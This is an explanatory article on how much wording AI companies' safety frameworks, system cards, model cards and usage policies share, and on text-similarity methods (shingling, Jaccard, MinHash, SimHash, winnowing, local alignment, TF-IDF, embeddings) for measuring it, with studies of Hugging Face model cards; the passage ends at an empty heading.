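# Boilerplate and copied text in AI companies' safety frameworks, system cards and usage policies

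## The documents and how they come to share text

Companies that build large AI models publish most of their writing about safety in four kinds of document: safety frameworks, model cards, system cards and usage policies. Company staff write all four, for different readers, and mostly began doing so voluntarily. Regulators in California and the European Union now rely on some of these documents, so outsiders have a practical reason to ask how much of the text is specific to the company that published it.

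### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it tests for and responds to severe risks from its most capable models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), with chapters on risk reports, outside review and internal governance. Companies revise these policies often. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023 on its page *Published company policies*. Readers of safety frameworks include government officials, outside researchers who grade them, and the company's own staff, who have to follow them.

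A model card describes one model's purpose, training, performance and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections, from basic details of the model to caveats. The paper includes two completed cards, one for a program that detects smiling faces in photographs and one for a public model that detects toxic comments. Its intended readers for the cards ranged from software developers choosing between models to people affected by a model's output. Anyone who releases a model can write a card, and both hobbyists and large companies do.

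System cards are much longer. Each one describes a released AI system, its safety tests and its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers a single model that the company released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. The card for the preceding Fable model ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside reader's review. Some companies call this kind of document a "model card".

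A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model. Anthropic's, for example, forbids using Claude to develop weapons. The main readers of a usage policy are customers and the employees who need to cite a rule when they close an account.

### From model cards to legal duties

Mitchell and colleagues presented their proposal at a conference in January 2019. Safety frameworks came more than four years later. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and that September Anthropic became the first company to publish one. The British government, which was preparing an international summit on AI safety for November, encouraged companies to publish their safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed practices that such policies might include. So a company drafting its first framework in 2024 had a published example and an official list to work from.

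At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The commitments outlined what a framework should contain. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would keep risk below them, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy a model. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Of the other eight signatories, six had published no such framework, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, according to another METR page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

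The European Union's AI Act then introduced legal duties, which have applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) requires companies that sign it to write a safety framework, and a report on each model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk, and to give the EU's AI Office access to both. They have to publish only summaries, and those only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this as too little transparency. The rule also limits what outsiders can learn by comparing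 texts, because they may see only summaries while the regulator has the fuller versions.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a "large frontier developer" to publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics, including risk thresholds, third-party assessment and the security of unreleased models. Any frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. A system card or model card can serve as the transparency report.

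In that section, the restrictions on use come closest to a usage policy. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) puts the threshold for the heavier duties at a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and yearly revenue above $500 million. It gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

Some companies responded by writing a second framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework (a safety framework written to meet a legal duty) and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary one. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026, publishing its *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its older Preparedness Framework. The newer document serves as both OpenAI's framework under California law and its public summary under the EU Code.

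GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the early company frameworks also served as a foundation for regulation. Regulators took up ideas that companies had published, and companies now write for those regulators, so some shared language is to be expected even without copying.

### Boilerplate, templates and text reuse

People tend to use "boilerplate" for any repeated text. Three terms are needed here, because they come apart in practice.

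Boilerplate is standard wording that many organisations could use unchanged and that gives little information about any one of them. A fair example is the opening of OpenAI's framework, which describes the company as "committed to safely developing and deploying highly capable AI models".

A template is a document or form written for others to fill in or adapt. One example is the set of nine sections suggested for a model card. Another is the Model Documentation Form, which the European Commission offers on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* for providers to record information the AI Act requires of them.

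Text reuse is the appearance of the same or nearly the same passage in two documents, whatever the cause. It need not be boilerplate. OpenAI's two frameworks share a threshold for biological and chemical risk, which is whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Only the label differs, "High" in the older framework and "Tier 2" in the newer. The passage names a kind of person and a baseline year, which makes it too specific to call empty. Boilerplate can also occur without text reuse, as when companies say in different words that they take safety seriously. A program that looks for matching passages will find the shared threshold but miss these statements.

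### Six ways to end up with the same words

Matching text can come about in at least six ways:

1. Direct copying. The writer of one document lifts a passage from another company's. Published frameworks are easy to find, and the companies that came after Anthropic could read its policy before they wrote theirs.
2. A common template. Two writers fill in the same form and leave its headings or sample sentences in place. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) lists several tools for producing model cards, including one from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and one from the US Census Bureau. For safety frameworks, METR (2025) has put an example document into the public domain.
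3. Wording from a law or official code. OpenAI's definition of cyber risk, for instance, follows the EU Code almost word for word.
4. A shared adviser or author. METR offers to help companies that are working on safety policies. A law firm with two AI clients, or an employee who changes jobs, could carry phrases across in the same way.
5. A company's own earlier text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out less than four weeks apart. Both introduce their contents with the sentence "Here, we describe a set of pre-deployment evaluations in the following areas".
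6. Independent arrival at the same idea. METR lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the dangers that the frameworks most commonly address. People describing the same danger in the same technical vocabulary will sometimes produce similar sentences.

A single document can draw on several sources. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains wording from the EU Code and from OpenAI's own earlier policy, and it credits METR with the original proposal for such policies. Its sources therefore have to be traced passage by passage.

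### Telling the causes apart

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes similar phrases from Anthropic and OpenAI. One Anthropic threshold covers help to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", and an OpenAI threshold covers help to "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". One company may have borrowed from the other, both may have consulted the same biosecurity specialists, or each may have asked separately who is the least skilled person worth worrying about and reached the same answer. The wording fits all three explanations equally well. A long identical passage would make coincidence unlikely, but it could still come from copying, a template, a legal source or a shared adviser.

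Evidence from outside the matching passage helps, starting with dates, since a text cannot have come from one that did not yet exist. Dates are becoming easier to establish because the EU Code requires a version number, a date and a log of changes with each update of a framework, and California requires a large developer to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. But publication dates can mislead. The EU Code went through several rounds of drafting with feedback from AI providers, according to its chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A phrase could in principle have entered the Code from a company's comments and later appeared in that company's framework, and the published dates would show only that the Code came before the framework.

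Acknowledgements are better evidence where they exist, though they usually cover less than a reader might assume. OpenAI's credit to METR shows that OpenAI drew on METR for the general idea of such a policy, but not that it took any particular sentence from METR.

Shared errors and oddities are probably the best evidence of copying, because two people rarely make the same odd choice independently. Examples include a misspelling, a cross-reference to a section that does not exist, or a placeholder that nobody filled in. OpenAI's framework has a small example. It is written in American English, but one page has both "threat modeling" and "systemic risk modelling". The EU Code spells "modelling" with two l's, and OpenAI wrote the framework partly to satisfy the Code, so it is hard to explain the second spelling except as copied from there.

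### Why shared wording matters

Readers may mistake standard wording for a considered promise. If a framework commits a company to "appropriate" mitigations, a reader may suppose that someone at the company has worked out what those are. But the wording would be the same whether or not anyone had, and it gives an outsider nothing to check later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies, found commitments vague enough that it was difficult to determine whether the companies had kept them. California forbids a large developer to make materially false statements about complying with its own framework, but such a statement is hard to prove false when almost any conduct would count as compliance.

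Repetition also affects how people read. The reviewer of the Claude Fable 5 card had recently read three "very similar documents" and chose to gloss over whatever had not changed much. That is sensible with 319 pages to cover, but a small but important change in a familiar paragraph could go unnoticed.

Shared structure also makes the documents easier to compare. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to follow a standard form so that people could compare models. When every card has a heading for training data, readers can easily spot an empty entry, but few will notice if a company writing without a template leaves the subject out. METR could tabulate which of twelve companies had set conditions for halting development partly because their frameworks had enough elements in common.

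The origin of a sentence also doesn't determine how strongly it binds a company. A company that copies a strict rule from a competitor into its California framework has to comply with it just as if its own staff had thought of it, while a company that writes its own text may commit itself to nothing. Shared wording, shared commitments and shared behaviour therefore each need separate evidence. Two companies may promise the same test in different words, or they may adopt the same paragraph but only one of them may run the test. Sociologists who study organisations use the term "isomorphism" for the way organisations in one field grow alike, and "decoupling" for a gap between the policy an organisation displays and what it does.

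## How shared text is measured, and what each method misses

Shared wording is easier to measure than shared commitments or conduct, because a program can count it. Most of the counting methods come from other fields. Search-engine engineers built several to avoid indexing the same web page twice, and biologists built another to line up genetic sequences. Many of the problems below arise because these methods weren't designed for company policies.

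### Cleaning the text

Before comparing two documents, a researcher has to turn each into a plain sequence of words. Companies publish their policies as PDFs or web pages, which also contain text that isn't part of the policy, such as page numbers, running headers, menus and cookie notices. Srinath, Wilson and Giles (2020), in *Privacy at Scale*, collected about a million website privacy policies and used a program to strip out menus, banners and advertisements. Converting a PDF sometimes also turns joined letters such as "ff" into one odd character, so "sufficient" in one document fails to match "sufficient" in another.

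The usual next step is to convert the text to lower case and remove punctuation. Some researchers also reduce words to their stems, so that "backgrounds" becomes "background", and delete very common words. Deleting common words is risky with policies because many standard deletion lists include "not" and "will", so a promise not to deploy a model could become identical to a promise to deploy it.

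### Shingles, Jaccard similarity and containment

The usual unit of comparison is the shingle, a run of *w* consecutive words, where the researcher picks *w*. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, set out the method in 1997 for finding near-identical web pages. A program lists the different shingles in each document and counts how many appear on both lists. Jaccard similarity is that count divided by the number of different shingles in the two documents together:

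J(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

S(A) is the set of shingles in document A. The top line is the number of shingles that appear in both sets, and the bottom line is the number that appear in at least one. The ratio ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Broder called it "resemblance", but it is more commonly named after Paul Jaccard, a Swiss botanist who had earlier used it to compare the plants of different places.

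The policy excerpts that METR compiled include a good test case from G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 gives its biological threshold as "When an AI's capabilities could facilitate biological security threats, necessitating strict, proactive measures". Its sentence on cyber threats is identical except that "cybersecurity" replaces "biological security".

The biological sentence has 13 words, which make 11 three-word shingles, and the cyber sentence has 12 words, which make 10. Four shingles match at the start, from "when an AI's" to "capabilities could facilitate", and three match at the end, from "threats necessitating strict" to "strict proactive measures". The sentences therefore share 7 of 11 + 10 − 7 = 14 distinct shingles, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, a high score for two sentences about different dangers.

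OpenAI's "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and Anthropic's "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" describe nearly the same person, but their similarity is 0. Each phrase has seven words and therefore five three-word shingles, none of which match. The extra "a", the word "relevant" and the plural "s" break up every three-word run the phrases would otherwise share.

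The scores depend heavily on the length of the shingle:

| Words per shingle | G42's two sentences | OpenAI's and Anthropic's phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 14 (0.79) | 3 of 11 (0.27) |
| 2 | 9 of 14 (0.64) | 0 of 12 (0) |
| 3 | 7 of 14 (0.50) | 0 of 10 (0) |
| 5 | 3 of 14 (0.21) | 0 of 6 (0) |
| 7 | 0 of 13 (0) | 0 of 2 (0) |

Short shingles match ordinary English phrases, while long ones miss lightly edited passages because, as Broder pointed out, changing one word affects *w* shingles. The score also depends on how the text is cleaned. If the labels in front of G42's sentences ("Biological Threats", "Offensive Cybersecurity") stay in, it falls to 7 of 18, or 0.39. If the program splits "AI's" at the apostrophe, it rises to 8 of 15, or 0.53. These choices would change the score less in a long document, but readers can't reproduce a study's figures unless it states its shingle size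 and cleaning rules.

Jaccard similarity also works badly when one text is much longer than the other. Suppose a company copies a 300-word clause, complete, into a framework of 9,000 words. The Jaccard similarity of the clause and the framework is only about 0.03, because most of the framework's shingles are not in the clause. Broder's other measure, containment, divides by the shingles of one document alone:

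C(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|

The containment of the clause in the framework is 1, so containment is the better measure for checking whether a framework includes a passage from a law or from METR's public-domain example.

Broder also cautioned that each version of a paper may closely resemble the next, while version 100 has little in common with version 1. The same could happen across the nine versions of Anthropic's policy, or with a passage that several companies copied and adapted in turn. A low similarity score between two frameworks therefore doesn't rule out a common source.

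### Shortcuts for very large collections

Twelve safety frameworks make 66 pairs, which a laptop can compare in full, but larger collections need shortcuts. Broder, Glassman and colleagues analyzed 30 million web documents in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*. Comparing every pair would have taken about a quadrillion comparisons, so they used the technique now called MinHash.

MinHash assigns each shingle an effectively random number and keeps only the smallest numbers from each document. Sorting the 14 different shingles in G42's two sentences by these numbers shuffles them, so each is equally likely to come first. Seven of the 14 are in both sentences, so the chance of drawing a shared one is 7/14, which is the Jaccard similarity. Repeated draws give an estimate of that similarity without a full comparison. Broder thought 100 samples reasonable and 200 more than enough. With 100, an estimate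 of a true similarity of 0.5 will typically be off by about 0.05.

SimHash compresses a document even further, into a fingerprint of perhaps 64 ones and zeros. The mathematics comes from Charikar's *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (2002), and *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) describes the procedure. The program turns each word or phrase into its own string of 64 bits and keeps a running total for each of the 64 positions. If a bit is 1, the program adds the word's weight to the total for that position, and if the bit is 0, it subtracts the weight. Each positive total then becomes a 1 in the fingerprint and each negative total a 0. Similar documents get similar fingerprints. If each document is treated as a vector of word weights and the angle between two of them is θ, the chance that their fingerprints agree on any one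 bit is 1 − θ/π.

Manku and colleagues tested this on 8 billion web pages. They flagged two pages as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most 3 of the 64 bits, and checked a sample of pairs by hand. Precision (the proportion of flagged pairs that really were near-duplicates) and recall (the proportion of near-duplicate pairs that were flagged) were both near 0.75.

SimHash is much less useful for finding a shared paragraph. When Srinath and colleagues compared randomly chosen privacy policies, the fingerprints differed by 30.9 bits on average. That is barely below the 32 bits expected by chance, even though the documents were all privacy policies.

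Winnowing stores some of a document's short runs of text with their positions, so that a program can point to the copied passage. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken published the method in *Winnowing* in 2003 and used it in MOSS, which detects plagiarism in programming assignments. The user sets a noise threshold *k* and a guarantee threshold *t*. The program ignores matches shorter than *k* and finds every match of length at least *t*. It converts every run of length *k* into a number, slides a window of *t* − *k* + 1 numbers along the sequence, and keeps the smallest number in each window.

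Schleimer and colleagues measured length in characters, but the arithmetic is the same for words. With *k* = 5 and *t* = 12, the window covers eight numbers. The program catches at least part of any shared passage of twelve words or more and ignores anything under five. On random data, it stores about 2 in 9 of the numbers. Earlier methods that kept, say, every number divisible by some fixed value could miss a long shared passage entirely.

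### Finding a copied passage inside a longer text

All of these methods need short runs of words to match exactly. Local alignment tolerates small edits. Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published it in 1981 for comparing genetic sequences, and it works equally well on sequences of words. The program fills in a table with one row for each word of the first text and one column for each word of the second:

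H(i, j) = max{0, H(i−1, j−1) + s(i, j), H(i−1, j) − g, H(i, j−1) − g}

H(i, j) is the best score for matching passages that end at word *i* of one text and word *j* of the other. s(i, j) is a reward if those two words match and a penalty if they don't, and *g* is the penalty for skipping a word. The zero allows a passage to begin anywhere. The largest number in the table marks the end of the best match, and the program traces back from there to find where the match begins.

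If each matching word earns 2 points and each mismatched or skipped word loses 1, G42's sentences score 20. They earn 12 points for their first six words, lose 2 where one has "biological security" and the other has "cybersecurity", and earn 10 for their last five words. The whole sentence counts as a single match. OpenAI's and Anthropic's phrases score 4, earning 6 points for "with", "basic" and "technical" and losing 2 for two skipped words. That is better than zero, but any two documents containing "of the" would also score 4.

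Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, brought local alignment to political science. They divided the bills of the 2009–10 US Congress into 119,704 sections and used a faster filter to reduce the 7.2 billion possible pairs to 1.6 million, which they then aligned. They traced 312 of the 432 substantive sections of the Affordable Care Act to sections of 204 earlier bills. One of the 312, on break time for nursing mothers, matched a section of an earlier Senate bill, although the matching passages made up only 59% and 55% of the two sections.

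Others have used the method to trace model bills, which interest groups write for state legislators to introduce. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* finds the 100 documents most similar to a given bill, then aligns each one with the bill. Its developers chose alignment because a lobbyist might have written one page of a 900-page bill, and comparing whole documents would probably miss that page. The same problem arises when an AI company borrows one paragraph for a long framework.

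Even a long match may not show that two texts share an idea. Researchers have tested the method most carefully on legislation, where Wilkerson and colleagues read 3,400 matches from the higher-scoring half of those involving the health-care law. Only about 16% contained the same policy idea. Another 15% contained different ideas in similar wording, such as a subsidy for training nurses and one for training dentists. The largest group was standard provisions, such as those that set up a commission or require a report.

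They narrowed the matches down by keeping only those containing "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended". Nearly all the shared policy ideas (99.7%) included one of these, compared with 70% of the other matches. Someone studying safety frameworks could easily start the same way, using "will", "must", "should" and "may".

### Comparing vocabulary

TF-IDF cosine similarity ignores word order. It represents each document as a list of weights, one for each word in the collection:

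weight of word *t* in document *d* = tf(t, d) × log(N / n(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents, and n(t) is the number of documents that contain the word. The British computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones proposed the idea behind the second factor in 1972: a word that few documents use is a better clue to what a document is about. The similarity of two documents is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights:

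cos(A, B) = Σ a(t) b(t) / (√Σ a(t)² × √Σ b(t)²)

Cosine similarity on weighted word counts runs from 0, when the documents have no weighted words in common, to 1, when they use them in the same proportions. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, applied it to the cards and other records of AI models. They also tried cosine similarity on plain word counts and a count of the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, and reached the same broad conclusions with all three.

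Measures that ignore word order can miss important differences in a document full of conditions. "We will test the model before we deploy it" and "We will deploy the model before we test it" contain the same words, so the cosine similarity of their word counts is 1. Three-word shingles distinguish them better, because the sentences share only 2 of 12 distinct shingles.

The weights also depend on which documents are in the collection. In a collection of twelve frameworks, a word that all twelve use gets a weight of zero, since log(12/12) = 0. This probably applies to "risk" and "model". A word that appears in only one framework gets the highest weight, even if it is only a product name. Adding a thirteenth framework would change the measured similarity of two existing frameworks, even if their text stayed the same.

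Word order seems to help only a little in finding similar policies. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) tested cosine similarity, which ignores word order, and local alignment, which uses it, against tables in which a legislators' organisation had grouped state bills by subject. On a summary measure of precision and recall, cosine similarity scored 0.15 and local alignment 0.17, compared with 0.06 for random guessing. Alignment did reliably better, but neither method came close to finding most of the related bills.

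### Comparing meaning

Embedding similarity is meant to catch the same idea in different words. A language model turns each text into a list of several hundred or more numbers, and the researcher compares two texts by taking the cosine between their lists. A forerunner, latent semantic indexing, dates from 1990. Sentence-BERT, which Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych published in 2019, made it practical to compare large numbers of sentences this way. An embedding model would probably put OpenAI's and Anthropic's phrases about technical backgrounds close together, as a human reader would.

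It would probably also put G42's two sentences close together. Developers train these models to give similar numbers to texts likely to occur in similar contexts, and a text's context depends most on its subject. Every safety framework is about dangerous capabilities, tests and safeguards. Whether the company "will" or "may" run a test, or runs it before or after release, changes the numbers much less. With many models, even unrelated texts score well above zero, so a similarity of 0.85 between two frameworks might mean only that both are safety frameworks.

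Comparing embeddings sentence by sentence helps, as does checking the scores against other writing on the same subject, such as academic papers on AI risk. If a framework scores as close to a journal article as to a competitor's framework, the score reflects the shared topic rather than shared wording. Embeddings are probably most useful for finding candidate pairs for someone to read.

*Are all LLMs the same?* (Kayser-Bril, 2025) compares lists of historical events written by several AI models. Two of the entries, "First successful atomic bomb used in warfare" and "Enola Gay takes off for Hiroshima", describe the same event with hardly a word in common, so comparing their wording would miss the match. Kayser-Bril compared the dates instead and ignored the descriptions. For safety frameworks, the equivalent is to have people record what each company commits to and compare those records.

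### The share of a document that is common wording

Pairwise scores can't show how much of one company's document is standard for its industry. Accounting researchers, among them Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence, have a measure for this, which they developed for annual reports. The researcher chooses a phrase length, often four words, and a cutoff for how many firms must use a phrase before it counts as common. Then:

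boilerplate share of document *d* = words of *d* in common phrases / all words of *d*

If a framework has 5,000 words and 600 of them fall within common phrases, its share is 12%. Some versions of this measure count every word in any sentence that contains a common phrase. This gives higher figures, so shares from different studies may not be comparable.

The measure can't tell whether common wording is informative, so a precise threshold that enough companies adopted would add to each one's boilerplate share.

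### False alarms

Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai (2013), in *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting*, give an example of a false alarm. A program that compares a company's outgoing emails with confidential ones to prevent leaks flags an invitation to play poker because it ends with the same signature block as a confidential email.

Broder and colleagues found that nearly all of their most common shingles were machine-generated and could make unrelated pages look alike, so they ignored any shingle that appeared in more than 1,000 documents. Headers, footers and other repeated page elements cause the same problem in policy documents if they are left in after cleaning. In a set of PDFs, deleting any line that recurs on most pages will remove much of this text.

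Technical terms are harder to avoid. In METR's excerpts, Google DeepMind and Microsoft both write "a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear". This gives them four shared three-word shingles that don't describe either company's policy. Replacing the expression with "CBRN" throughout removes all four. Definitions can also add many matches, so it makes sense to score glossaries separately from the policies.

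Quoted law also produces matches. To account for this, the researcher can build a reference set from California's statute, the EU Code and the Seoul commitments, and have the program mark every shingle that appears in it. The researcher then reports the similarity with and without the marked shingles. The difference shows how much of the overlap could have come from official texts. Legal wording can still bind the company, so deleting it altogether would go too far.

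Shapira and colleagues ignored phrases that appeared in too many non-confidential documents. They also allowed phrases to skip words. If the program reduces "backgrounds" to its stem and may skip one word, it finds "basic technical background" in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's phrases, a match that ordinary shingles missed. Skipping words also creates many more possible phrases, and so more accidental matches.

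Another approach is to reduce the score of a common passage without removing it. Linder and colleagues took each matching passage, measured its average cosine similarity to 1,000 other matches chosen at random, and adjusted its score:

adjusted score = original score × (1 − average similarity)

A match that scores 200 keeps 180 points if its average similarity to the others is 0.1, but only 80 if the average is 0.6. Discounting matches this way avoids the need to label passages by hand. Wilkerson and colleagues did label them, and used the labels to train a program that recognised standard provisions correctly about 86% of the time.

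The people who developed these remedies regarded common wording as a nuisance. Anyone studying boilerplate is looking for that wording, and a program that discards common phrases at the start will miss most of it. Researchers therefore need to count common phrases separately.

### Baselines, thresholds and small numbers

A similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. If two safety frameworks share 6% of their shingles, they may be unusually similar, or they may share no more than any two corporate policies do. Laufer and colleagues used randomly paired models as their baseline. For safety frameworks, a sensible baseline is a set of unrelated policies from the same industry, such as the AI companies' privacy policies or codes of conduct, which have the same kind of author and the same legal caution but a different subject. If pairs of those policies also share 6%, the frameworks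 are no more alike than company policies in general.

Srinath and colleagues measured a baseline within one kind of document by calculating the Jaccard similarity of 10 million pairs of privacy policies, using three-word shingles. Most pairs had little in common, but thousands shared whole sentences or paragraphs. An average over all the pairs would not reveal these pairs, so a study should report the spread of scores as well as the average.

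It is also useful to compare two versions of one company's framework, which shows how high the score goes when the writer certainly had the earlier text. In Kayser-Bril's experiment, two lists from ChatGPT shared 18% of their events, while a list from ChatGPT and one from Google's Gemini shared 14%. Without the 18% figure, 14% would look like evidence that the two models are very different.

Choosing a threshold means deciding which errors to accept. Broder grouped web pages at a similarity of 0.5, which would miss nearly all borrowing of single paragraphs. Wilkerson and colleagues used a cutoff alignment score of 1,046, which caught 97% of the shared policy ideas in their labelled sample, but about a third of the matches it accepted were wrong. Other studies can't reuse that cutoff because scores depend on how matches are counted. Wilkerson and colleagues' scores grew with each matching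 character, while Linder and colleagues scored matching words and got high precision from cutoffs a little above 100. With 66 pairs of frameworks, a researcher can use a low threshold and read everything above it.

The small number of companies is harder to correct for. Each of the twelve appears in 11 of the 66 pairs, so one company with an unusual style affects a sixth of the results. The pairs therefore aren't independent, which violates an assumption of standard significance tests. Linder and colleagues had the same problem with 1,225 pairs of US states, so they shuffled the states' labels 5,000 times to see how often chance would produce a pattern as strong as the one they observed.

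Shuffling also works for twelve companies, but it can't make weak evidence strong. Suppose the same law firm advised two of the companies, and their frameworks were the most similar pair. Even if the law firm had no influence, those two would be the most similar pair about once in 66 times. If the researcher noticed the similarity before looking for a connection between the companies, the evidence would be weaker still, because almost any two AI companies have something in common.

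## Repeated text in large collections of model cards

Hugging Face hosts more than a million and a half model cards that anyone can download, so small sample size isn't a problem. Hobbyists and small teams wrote most of these cards, which makes them weak evidence about the leading companies, but they show what happens when a very large number of people document their work with the same few templates.

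### Family resemblance

Laufer and colleagues collected 1,247,149 model cards from a set of 1.86 million models to find out how much related models resemble each other. About a third of the models had no card, and the median card had about 238 words.

Developers on Hugging Face often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a narrower job. The site records which model came from which, so the researchers could draw family trees. They sampled pairs of related models and measured how similar each pair was using word counts, TF-IDF weights and character edits. They did this separately for the models' metadata (labels such as licence, language and task) and the text of their cards.

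In both kinds of text, members of a family generally resembled each other more than models paired at random, and two children of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude from the second result that the children tend to change in the same direction, because if each developer had copied the parent's text and changed it at random, the children would have resembled each other less than they resembled the parent.

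For the cards, I expect software explains much of this. A company releasing a base model usually writes its own card, while someone who fine-tunes that model may accept whatever card the training software produces. If someone else does the same, the cards for the two fine-tuned models share a template that the base model's card doesn't use.

The scores can't confirm this, because none of the three measures locates copied passages. Two cards for Spanish speech models will share vocabulary even if their developers never saw each other's work. Laufer and colleagues also warn that Hugging Face has changed its forms and automatic text over the years, which can alter the cards even if developers do nothing differently.

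Their other findings about the cards are easier to interpret. On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of the models derived from another model had cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

### Forms that nobody filled in

Those two phrases come from default notices. For example, a training program wrote the Hugging Face card for a model called *no_need_to_name_this* and left a hidden comment saying so, which advised, "You should probably proofread and complete it, then remove this comment." Nobody did, and the headings for the model's description, its intended uses and its data all still have "More information needed" underneath. The introduction gives the training data as "an unknown dataset". Only the technical settings for training are filled in, because the program had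 recorded those.

A second default template produces cards titled *Model Card for Model ID*. In one of them, the first ten fields, from the developer's name to a demo link, all read "More Information Needed".

The 30% figure therefore counts only notices that developers left in place. It includes cards that developers completed but forgot to remove the notice from, and it misses cards where they deleted the notice and wrote nothing else. It can also miss other templates. For example, the opening of another Hugging Face card with the same title describes the card as "a base template for new models" and contains neither phrase.

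An earlier study, *What's documented in AI?*, used keywords to find out which sections developers had filled in. It covered the 32,111 cards on Hugging Face in October 2022, when about 43% of models had one. The researchers also looked separately at the 100 most downloaded models with cards:

| Section | All cards | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
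| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Training is the easiest part of a model card for software to fill in without help, so some of the lead that training sections have probably reflects the tools rather than developers' priorities. The effect of tools is clear in the environmental sections, where 542 of the 639 came from one company's tool, first called AutoNLP and then AutoTrain, and matched its template exactly. Without those, only 97 of the 32,111 cards would have had an environmental section.

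Those 542 sections repeat the same text, but they can still be informative. The tool tracks carbon emissions during training, so the standard sentence can come with a figure for that model. A program that only measured matching words would treat the sentence much like "More information needed".

Standard wording was also common in some of the better cards. Disclaimers, such as a warning that a model is "not intended for production", appeared in 89% of the limitations sections among the top 100, compared with 12% across all cards. Limits of the training data also came up more often in the top 100 (51% against 30%). Longer cards have room for both, so a high count of stock disclaimers doesn't reliably indicate a careless author.

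These averages matter less if few people use the models, and an average over every card on the site mostly describes models that hardly anyone has noticed. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 2.67 million repositories and removed the newest and smallest, which left 967,002. Only 66,909 remained after they removed models with fewer than two "likes" from users. Within that group, the popular models had longer cards, with more code examples and more links to papers.

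### A draft standard and a misleading score

In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) compared the headings in small samples of cards, and the words in the whole collection of 1,576,152, with a draft standard for documenting models and datasets. A consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency, had prepared the draft.

In its comparison of headings, the paper counted a card as matching if at least one of its headings overlapped sufficiently with a heading in the draft, which it calls the lowest bar for compliance. For the part of the draft that deals with models, 54% of cards passed among 39 of the most popular models, and 35% passed among 92 models that were more typical. Under a stricter rule based on character edits, the figures were 44% and 29%.

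To compare wording, they pooled the word counts from all the cards and compared them with the draft's. The cosine similarity was 0.447, an angle of about 63 degrees (the paper gives 45). Because the cards are pooled, this figure doesn't measure how closely any single card follows the draft.

Apart from common words like "the", the four most frequent words in the cards were "information", "needed", "model" and "optional". Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest that developers prefer specific, practical terms while the draft uses more abstract ones. A simpler explanation is that hundreds of thousands of cards contain "More Information Needed" many times, along with field names marked "optional". "Information" is also among the ten most frequent words in the draft, so unfilled fields may have raised the similarity score.

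If a placeholder appears thirty times in a card, a word count includes all thirty, but Jaccard similarity counts each distinct shingle once, so the repeats add nothing. A researcher who forgets to remove placeholders could therefore get very different results from the two methods.

The word lists may also be unreliable. Bajcsy and Keyrouz list 28 words from the draft as appearing in none of the cards, including "number", "available" and "base". That can't be right for "base", which is in the default sentence quoted above and is common on the website in the phrase "base model". It seems much more likely that there was a fault in cleaning the text than that the cards never use these words.

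### Many headings, little underneath

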